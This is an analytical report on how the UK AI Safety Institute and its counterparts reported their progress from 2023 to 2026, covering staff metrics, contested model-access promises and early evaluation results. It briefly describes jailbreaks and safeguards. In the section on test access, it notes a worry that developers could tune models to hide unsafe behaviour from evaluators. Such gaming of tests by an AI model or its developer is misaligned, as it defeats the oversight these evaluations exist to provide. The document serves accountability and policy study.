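# How government AI safety institutes have reported their own progress, and how those reports hold up

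## What the institutes are and what their progress reports contain

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises the state. Most have no power to regulate. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. Two years later, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, listed seven more, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

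The UK institute has published accounts of its own progress since September 2023, and some of its counterparts have done so occasionally. Judging whether the claims in these accounts are true is easier than judging whether true claims show that anything would have gone differently without the institute.

### Why governments wanted tests of their own

In 2023 a handful of companies built the most capable models and ran most of the safety tests on them. UK ministers complained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK body's founding paper, that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. They added that developers followed no common standard of quality, and that tests touching on national security required very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the UK body since June, had already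 written in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) that without a neutral third party, AI companies risked "marking their own homework".

AI progress had also surprised officials. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, likened the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik in her foreword to the founding paper. The UK government admitted in its October 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* that AI capabilities had appeared faster than it expected and might exceed what it had been able to assess.

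On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, counted 28 signatories to the summit's declaration on the risks of AI, including the United States, China and the EU. Leading AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models, and the UK government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

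The new institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The UK government gave it three functions: to test advanced systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Ministers hoped that its tests would give early warning of the most worrying risks.

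Progress on a mission to minimise surprise is hard to measure. It would require comparing what ministers expected before each new model with what the model turned out to do, and the founding paper contains no plan for recording those expectations. By the first anniversary, the institute's leaders had restated the mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). The current wording, on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, refers to a scientific understanding of the risks and adds that the institute develops and tests mitigations. An institute can show that it has supplied understanding by pointing to its publications, which is much easier than showing that nobody was surprised.

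### Names and dates

The UK body has had four names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the US standards agency. The American body and the international network that links the national institutes have each changed names once.

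| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | In operation by April 2024, when it signed a testing agreement with the UK |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
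| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 |
| International network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

Sources disagree about the date of the latest UK renaming. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, places it in January 2025, while the institute itself gives 14 February. The institute's date is correct. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days after the event that he had announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The press release from his department, DSIT (2025), has the same date.

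### The reports

Seven documents hold most of what the UK institute has told the public about its own progress.

- 7 September 2023: the Frontier AI Taskforce publishes its first progress report, after what Hogarth counts as eleven weeks of work.
- 30 October 2023: the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) comes out two days before the Bletchley summit.
- 5 February 2024: Hogarth issues the third report, the first under the name AI Safety Institute.
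- 20 May 2024: the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) appears just before a second summit, in Seoul.
- 13 November 2024: Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and its chief technology officer, review the first year.
- December 2025: the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brings together results from two years of testing.
- 22 December 2025: the institute's new director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, lists ten achievements.

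Unlike the other six, the Trends Report is mainly a set of findings about AI models, and it reflects the institute's progress only indirectly, by showing what its staff can measure. The rest are closer to company newsletters, a comparison Hogarth invited when he wrote in the second report that effective start-ups send regular updates to their investors. All four progress reports and the first-year review also invite readers to apply for jobs, which gives the institute a reason to leave out its failures.

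The first four reports came out in under nine months, and later ones were less frequent. The AI Security Institute's dated list of organisational posts shows a thirteen-month gap between the first-year review and the next general review of the institute's work. In between, the institute posted test results, a research agenda and news of grants.

The other countries have no reports as regular as these. Information about their institutes' work is spread across announcements, individual test results and write-ups of joint exercises, such as a July 2025 account of an international test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf). Money may explain some of the difference. Rachovitsa called the UK institute the only well-resourced one.

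### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its protections hold. According to the founding paper, it is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. Ilott and Leung described three methods. In automated tests, software runs a model through hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a given threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In an uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial, some people attempt a task with AI help, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare the results. In one such comparison, the AI Security Institute asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval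 2.8 to 7.9).

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model to the public, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), it cannot patch the copies that other people run.

The UK institute relies on voluntary access, meaning that developers let it test their models by agreement, without any legal requirement, and can withdraw permission. This arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had told it that nobody outside the US could yet use the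 company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer may train the model to refuse malicious requests, or run a second system that catches harmful answers before the user sees them. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these measures, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. The AI Security Institute cautions that its jailbreak results record whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

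### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Claims of progress come in three types, illustrated here with invented examples. An input claim describes resources, such as "We hired twelve virologists this year." An output claim describes what the institute produced, such as "Our virologists tested three models and published their method." An outcome claim describes a change outside the institute, such as "A developer rebuilt its filter after our virologists bypassed it and obtained instructions for growing a pathogen."

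The UK reports contain inputs, outputs and claimed outcomes. Hogarth's "core KPI", or main performance indicator, for the institute was an input, the total number of years its researchers had spent in frontier AI. The three "products" he presented in the fourth report are outputs: safety tests, a free software package (Inspect) for running evaluations, and an international survey of the science of AI risk. Beaumont claimed an outcome when he wrote that the institute had helped to fix critical vulnerabilities.

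Each kind of claim needs a different check. Spending is the easiest to verify, since the taskforce's spending appeared in its parent department's annual accounts and was subject to Treasury controls. Anyone can download Inspect or read a published paper and judge its quality. For an outcome, the public usually has to rely on the institute or the company that made the change, and both have an interest in how it is reported.

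Even a well-documented outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the institute had not acted. If the developer in the invented example did rebuild its filter, its own staff may have found the hole a week earlier, or another outside tester might have found it soon after. Outside testers existed before any government had an institute. The Frontier AI Taskforce noted in its first report that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release for the ability to replicate and adapt on their own. An institute's effect should therefore be measured against a world that already has some private testing.

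Good evidence of counterfactual impact would include the developer's plans from before the test, a dated finding that was new to the developer, and a change that the developer made because of it. A comparison with similar models that the institute did not test would strengthen that evidence. Similarly, for ministers' decisions, minutes showing that a minister was leaning one way until a test result arrived would be much stronger evidence than a statement that the institute had briefed the minister.

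The reported interruption of access in 2026 is probably too short to serve as a natural experiment on whether companies released weaker safeguards when British testers were absent. The American review would also complicate any comparison.

Tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons perhaps have the strongest claim to counterfactual impact, since a private tester could not have run them. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Ilott and Leung explained that the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A lack of public proof is therefore only weak evidence that the institute had no effect.

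### Who reads the reports, and who pays

Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and ministers have controlled the institute's money throughout. The founding paper promised to maintain the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could demonstrate a "continued requirement" for it. In July 2026 ministers announced that they would scrap the technology department and move AI policy and engagement with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). That October the government pledged the institute a further £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

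An institute in this position has reason to stress its success, and so do the ministers who created it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release for the Trends Report, calls the institute "world-leading". The funding condition also gives the institute reason to say that the danger keeps growing. Ilott and Leung made both points in one review, writing that the institute had become world-leading and that its tests showed models "getting more powerful quarter by quarter". Both statements may well be true, but we would expect to read them even if the institute had achieved less.

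In November 2024 the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, with its existence and powers fixed by an act of parliament. The institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, welcomed the plan as a critical step towards the power and independence the institute required, which implies that it did not yet have enough of either.

The AI Security Institute relies on developers to grant it access voluntarily, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them and may also affect what it publishes. In the Trends Report, it wrote that it did not aim to compare specific models or developers, and it did not name the systems in its main safeguard comparisons. It may have had good security reasons for this, but without the names, readers cannot match a weakness to a company and ask whether the company fixed it.

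## 2023: the UK taskforce's first two reports on staff, partners and promised access

Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK taskforce, published his first report on 7 September 2023 and his second on 30 October. By the second report, the taskforce was 18 weeks old and had not published results from testing any model, so Hogarth mostly reported on staff, partner organisations and computers. He also reported that AI companies had promised to give government researchers access to their models, though the terms were much less settled than his first report implied.

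### £100 million and a start-up inside government

In April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out plans to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models (broad AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT) and on buying AI for public services. Ministers expected to launch the first public-service pilots within six months. Safety testing was not the taskforce's main purpose at that point, though ministers mentioned safety and reliability, partly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

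Seven weeks later, Prime Minister Sunak (2023) presented the same sum as safety funding, saying in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. On 28 September the minister Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, still gave the taskforce two jobs: supporting AI use in the public and private sectors, and evaluating AI's risks. Hogarth mentioned no public-service pilots in either progress report, so readers of those reports alone would not learn that the money had once had another purpose.

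Hogarth, who had founded a technology company and a venture capital fund, called the taskforce a start-up inside government. The UK government promised him delegated authority to make decisions quickly, but the taskforce was an ordinary part of the technology department. The department's top civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, and its staff followed the usual rules on conflicts of interest. Hogarth took the job unpaid, on top of his existing work, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. He brought in Oliver Ilott from the prime minister's private office to run the team.

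Five days after the first report, Hogarth explained the taskforce's purpose to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He described the "system card" that OpenAI released with GPT-4, a document summarising the company's own safety tests. He thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort, but that companies couldn't go on assessing their own work when the technology was so consequential. In a letter to the same committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) added that some national security tests could have legal consequences for private companies that ran them.

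At the same hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said that a central group of specialists brings outside expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. Hogarth gave no example in either report of another department using what his team knew.

### The board, the partners and the computers

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers in September. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, who ran the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, were the technical experts. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, joined to speak about AI in everyday use. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, who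 chaired the public research funder ARIA and represented the prime minister in planning the Bletchley summit.

Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and said he would announce more members in due course, but he named none in the October report.

A question about the independence of one adviser, Clifford, came up only in 2026, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern that he had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the taskforce had wanted to test. The appointment is not evidence that Clifford gave biased advice in 2023.

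By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, his second report. They did very different things:

- ARC Evals was to help assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit.
- Trail of Bits, a security company, was studying how AI might change cyberattacks.
- The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were joining on secondment to design tests of social effects.
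- Apollo Research was looking at how people might lose control of AI systems.
- OpenMined was building software to help governments and AI organisations do safety research together.

The taskforce had contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, according to a notice republished by North East Technology Park as *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The other three partners were the Center for AI Safety, RAND and Redwood Research.

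A contract, a secondment and a looser collaboration each add one to a count of partners. In September Hogarth wrote only that his team would be "engaging with" Redwood and researchers at RAND, but in October he listed both as partners. In its later list of posts on the AISI website, the institute counted six new partnerships between the two reports. The names add up to five, or seven if Redwood and RAND became partners only after September.

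In September Hogarth's researchers were getting computing power with help from Downing Street's data science team. In October he highlighted Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer in Bristol that the taskforce had "supported" the department and the university in establishing. He wrote that these strides fundamentally changed the projects his researchers could take on, although the machine was still unfinished. Before Hogarth took up his post, ministers had announced some £900 million for a national supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, of which Isambard-AI was the first component. The taskforce may have improved or sped up the Bristol project, but the government had already committed to buying computers on this scale.

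### Adding up years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived in June 2023, the department had a single frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience. Hogarth reported a total of over 50 years in September, 150 in October and 168 in his third report (Hogarth, 2024).

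| Date | Total years | Growth since the previous figure | Average gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | | |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | About 17-fold in 11 weeks | About 4 years |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | 3-fold in 7 weeks | About 14 years |
| January 2024 | 168 | 12% in roughly 13 weeks | About 1.4 years |

The taskforce grew more committed to the measure. Hogarth introduced it tentatively in September, writing "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI". In October he wrote that the first report had promised to hold the taskforce accountable by tracking the total, which was a firmer commitment than he had made. By February the total was the institute's "core KPI", just as growth in the total slowed sharply.

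The taskforce had a reasonable case for counting experience. Hogarth considered recruitment the taskforce's hardest problem, and told the Lords committee that private employers offered ten times as much as the government could pay. A government with one frontier AI researcher can't do much testing of frontier models, however large its budget. The team was almost certainly much stronger in October than in June.

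It is harder to say how much stronger the team became, because Hogarth never defined a year of frontier AI experience or published a breakdown by person. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and Hogarth did not say whether a part-time researcher counted in full. The total also favours long careers. A professor with 20 years in the field would add more to it than five engineers combined who had each spent three years training the latest models, though the engineers might run more tests.

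Headcounts give a rough check on the experience totals. Hogarth told the Lords committee in September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, which works out at about five years each. A written answer from that autumn, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces without a date, gave the number of researchers as 14. If the team was still that size at the end of October, its members averaged nearly 11 years each, about double the September figure. The team may have grown further by then, or the 150 years may have included people who were not on the department's staff.

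The February headcount is ambiguous too. Hogarth wrote that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers", and the institute's website later described them as 23 new researchers since October. If all 23 were new, they added only 18 years of experience between them, net of departures. More likely, 23 was the size of the whole team, with an average of about seven years each.

Some of the increase to 168 years may have come from existing staff gaining experience rather than from hiring. A team of 23 people gains almost six years of combined experience in three months, which would account for up to a third of the 18 extra years if the institute updated each person's record.

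By May 2024 the institute (AISI) was reporting a headcount of over 30 technical researchers instead of years of experience. A headcount is easier to understand and check, but the change ended the only series of figures that readers could follow from one report to the next.

### Two early departures

Hogarth announced four senior research recruits by name in the 2023 reports. In September he named Gal and David Krueger, a Cambridge specialist in deep learning and AI alignment. In October he added Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. Krueger and Chowdhury had left their roles by 5 February 2024.

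Krueger's departure was not very surprising, since Hogarth had recruited him to help plan the research programme before the summit. In February, Hogarth thanked him for six months' work as he returned to academia.

Chowdhury left about three months after Hogarth announced her arrival. He wrote that the two sides would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. The technology trade association techUK called her departure a "notable loss" in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). She had brought the kind of expertise in social effects that Harding had found missing from the board. The institute did hire Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

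To his credit, Hogarth disclosed both departures. But the total number of years rose over the same period, so readers could not have learned of the departures from that figure alone.

### From "early or priority access" to a chat window

Sunak announced on 12 June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He had secured the agreement in May at a Downing Street meeting with the three chief executives, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. A week after the announcement, the technology news site TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody knew exactly what the companies had pledged to share.

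The promise could have meant at least three things. The companies might hand over the model weights, which would let officials study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They might install a model on government computers secure enough for classified material. Or they might let officials use a model running on the companies' own computers, where company employees could watch the tests.

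In his September report Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", and he attributed the announcement to the prime minister, although Sunak had not called the access deep. Camrose repeated the stronger wording to Parliament on 28 September. The next day Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were still negotiating to examine the models' internal operations and that developers were reluctant. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, another summary of the same story, reported that the weights were among the things officials wanted to inspect.

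The companies refused to hand over the weights, TIME reported. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if one government got the weights, others would demand them too. Anthropic suggested giving officials the access it already sold to customers, according to the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, a fairly weak source. Officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

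Hogarth's October report was more cautious. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) still described a June commitment to "early and deeper access", but added that it had since been working with the companies to secure it. TIME does not date the end of the dispute over weights, so it is unclear whether Hogarth knew in September that the companies would refuse. However, he had presented the access as agreed when officials were still negotiating it three weeks later.

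"Deep" access could mean something other than access to a model's weights, such as a version of the model without its usual safeguards. But Hogarth also wrote that the access would leave his researchers unconstrained in their work on evaluations. In January 2025 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could probably be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had. By Hogarth's standard of unconstrained work, the companies had not delivered what he said they had promised.

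Some researchers worried that if companies could watch the institute's tests, they might adjust their models to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

Irving described how the testers worked around that restriction. They might ask for help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments for the first could do so for the second. This is sensible, but it assumes that the skill carries over. If a developer had removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, the test would overstate how dangerous the model was. The compromise also weakens one argument for a government tester, because officials can use secret knowledge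 to choose questions and judge answers but cannot test directly whether a model has that knowledge.

### Promises that outsiders could check

Almost everything Hogarth claimed to have achieved in 2023 was an input: money, advisers, researchers, partners and computing power. One would expect that of a body a few months old. The taskforce's promises are more useful for judging it, because some were specific enough to check later.

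The taskforce promised in its October report to give ten-minute demonstrations on the first day of the summit, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. This was the easiest promise to check, and Hogarth confirmed in February that the summit had opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. He had also predicted that they would be the most compelling presentations of AI risk by any government, which was much harder to test.

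In September Hogarth also planned to expand the team by "another order of magnitude", but set no deadline. Taken literally, that meant 500 years of experience or about 100 people. By February the institute had 168 years of experience and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024.

The access promise was vague enough that the companies could keep it fairly easily. Promising "early or priority" access did not commit them to sharing every model, or to sharing models before release. The promise also had no stated duration. TIME reported that by January 2025 the companies had let the institute test at least three frontier models before launch. In September 2026, British testers did not get Mythos 5.1, the first time a company had kept a major model from them before launch, according to a Financial Times story summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the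 FT reports*.

Hogarth gave the Lords committee a different test of his success, saying he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. Regular polling could have tracked whether people felt safer, although that also depends on the news and on what the companies do. He reported no polling in either progress report.

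## February to October 2024: the claim to test models before release

On 5 February 2024, Ian Hogarth wrote in his third progress report that the UK's AI Safety Institute had started testing leading AI companies' models before release. The institute had until then reported mainly on its staff, partners and computers, so this was its first claim to be doing the job ministers had created it for. Hogarth did not name the models or the companies. He traced the tests to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where he said nine leading AI companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

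A month later, UK ministers made a larger claim in the press release *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), crediting the institute with the world's first government evaluations of frontier AI "models before and after release". They concluded that the UK had the most advanced capability of any country to understand how to use AI safely, but being the first to evaluate models doesn't show that.

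The claim was narrower by May, when Hogarth wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had run its tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", and cited the Budget announcement. The March and May statements could both be true if the institute tested one model before release and others afterwards, but few readers of the press release would have guessed that.

Hogarth also reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more in due course. "Engagement" could mean that a company had handed over a model or only that it had discussed terms. The government was still using the word in May 2026, when it told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with" all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

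### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On the summit's second day, 11 governments, counting the EU as one, and ten named companies met to discuss testing. The group was much smaller than the list of countries that had signed the declaration, and China was absent. Britain, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023).

In that text, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that tests should take place before and after deployment. But no company committed to handing over a model, and the participants set no timetable, level of access or penalty for backing out.

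They also divided the work by country. Each government would see to outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries" and would plan to share the results with other countries where the model would be deployed. Most of the ten companies were American, so on a plain reading the US would arrange most of the tests and the UK would be told the results. The text still left governments free to protect their own citizens from models developed elsewhere.

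UK government officials used firmer language elsewhere, both on the web page introducing the text, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and in their account of the whole event, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The prime minister, Sunak, also used firmer language in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Source | What the companies did |
|---|---|
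| UK government, text on testing | "Recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests |
| UK government, web page introducing the text | "Agreed to collaborate" on tests |
| UK government, chair's summary | Agreed to "support" independent testing of their next models, and gave "commitments" to allow testing before deployment |
| Sunak, closing speech | Reached a "landmark agreement" with governments to work together on tests before release |
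| Hogarth, third report | Agreed that governments should test their models before release |
| AISI, fourth report | Agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations" |

By his fourth report, Hogarth had returned to something close to the weakest wording.

Accounts also differ on how many companies were involved. Hogarth's figure of nine probably comes from the ten names in the text on testing, with Google and Google DeepMind counted as one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, published a critique of the UK institute called *Safety first?* (2024). The critique lists four companies as having promised access before release: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

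The companies' public statements don't settle the matter. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the press release that closed the summit, quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it models.

The best evidence that companies made a real promise is the line about "commitments" in the chair's summary, but British officials wrote that line and did not name the companies or quote them. It seems most likely that some companies gave private or spoken assurances in November 2023, building on their loose promise of access that June, and that nobody wrote down terms precise enough to enforce.

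### The Politico dispute

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Its sources for OpenAI and Meta, which were about to release new models, were four people close to the matter. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without giving the institute a chance to test it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that had been one of the taskforce's partners in 2023, summarised the story in its newsletter and considered Claude 3 the most powerful language model available to the public.

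Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", but he also said that Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. That position is more consistent with the Bletchley text than with Sunak's account of it. People at other companies feared that testing would leak trade secrets or delay their releases.

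The Center for AI Safety took the story as a strong sign that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Several readers of its newsletter doubted that the companies had made a commitment at all. One reviewed the public record and concluded that the companies had probably made a handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but had broken no specific written promise. This reader also pointed out that none of the companies had denied making a commitment when Politico asked for comment. Their silence is some evidence of a commitment, but a company might well keep quiet to avoid contradicting a prime minister whose goodwill it wanted. The Center then revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

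Others disputed the reporting itself. On an online forum for AI safety researchers, one participant reported hearing privately that the article was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. The participant said this came from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, who could not say more because unreleased models were secret. A secondhand claim from unnamed insiders is weak evidence, but if the denial was true, that secrecy would be a good reason not to make it publicly.

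Others soon repeated the story without new evidence about what the companies had done, which made it look better confirmed than it was. The Ada Lovelace Institute, citing "recent reporting", said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access. According to Computer Weekly, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in May that it was concerned by suggestions that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test unreleased models, though it added "if true".

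The committee wanted the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, describe the tests, summarise the findings and say whether developers had changed anything as a result. It also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement, Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, understood the agreement to mean that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Experienced legislators thus believed that the agreement imposed an obligation that the text on testing doesn't contain.

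The July 2024 general election delayed the government's reply, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin, ministers wrote that work was continuing on securing access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment. Some of that work may have concerned new models or better terms, but it is hard to believe that the Bletchley summit had settled the question of access if officials were still negotiating it 14 months later.

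### Gemini Ultra and the models after it

In January 2025 TIME reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks beyond those already known. The institute had probably been testing Gemini Ultra when Hogarth made his claim, but the test was not public knowledge until TIME's report.

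The timing fits, since Google opened Gemini Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, three days after the third progress report. This is also consistent with Politico's account of Google DeepMind, and Gemini Ultra is very likely the single model that Hogarth mentioned in May. The claim to have tested a model before release therefore looks true, though the evidence for it is a news story with unnamed sources, published 11 months later.

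The Gemini Ultra test is weak evidence that the institute made a difference. If the testers found nothing new, Google presumably had no reason to change or delay the model because of them. The test might still have found something serious, and a clean result is worth having.

The institute later tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, as both companies stated in their launch documents. So two of the three companies that Politico had described as withholding access had provided it by January 2025. TIME reported no similar test for Meta. Politico's story may have been accurate in April and out of date by the autumn, or the companies may already have been sharing models when it appeared.

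The government could resolve this by publishing a list of models with dates, as the MPs asked. But in January 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, still told Parliament that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Secrecy is much easier to defend for an unreleased model than for one that went on sale two years earlier.

### The first published results

The institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, alongside the fourth progress report. AISI had run the tests in April on five language models already available to the public, so the results could not support its claims about testing before release. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The results covered three of the four testing areas Hogarth had listed in February (misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards) but not the fourth, societal impacts.

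To measure hacking ability, the researchers used "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They took 83 problems from a public competition for high school students and 12 from one for university students, and allowed three attempts at each. The most capable models solved more than half of the high school problems but struggled with the university ones.

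Some of the solutions might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also wrote ten private problems. The models did about equally well on these, which suggests that they had not just memorised the answers. This is only a rough check, because with ten problems each one changes the score by ten percentage points.

The researchers asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, written by experts, and compared the models with people who had PhDs or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models performed about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker.

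This was the most alarming capability result in the post, but it depends on a small number of experts. Two answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on advanced chemistry and on automating laboratory work, and 11 each answered some of the advanced biology questions. The institute acknowledged that the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to plan and carry out an experiment.

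Another AI model marked the answers. In a check against human markers, which the institute published, the model marked wrong answers as correct less than 1% of the time. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers on these was 0.52, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.8 between human markers.

To test autonomy, the researchers gave models software tools and set them short and long tasks. The short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take a human software engineer less than an hour. The long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. The researchers contradicted themselves about Green, writing first that they had evaluated it on both kinds of task and then that they had not assessed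 it on the long ones.

The institute also used a public benchmark called GAIA to compare rival systems with its own software for turning a model into an agent. Its software scored 25%, behind the leader at 32% and ahead of a rival at 24%. In the fourth progress report, Hogarth described this as being "firmly in the top 3 teams", although the next system was only one point behind.

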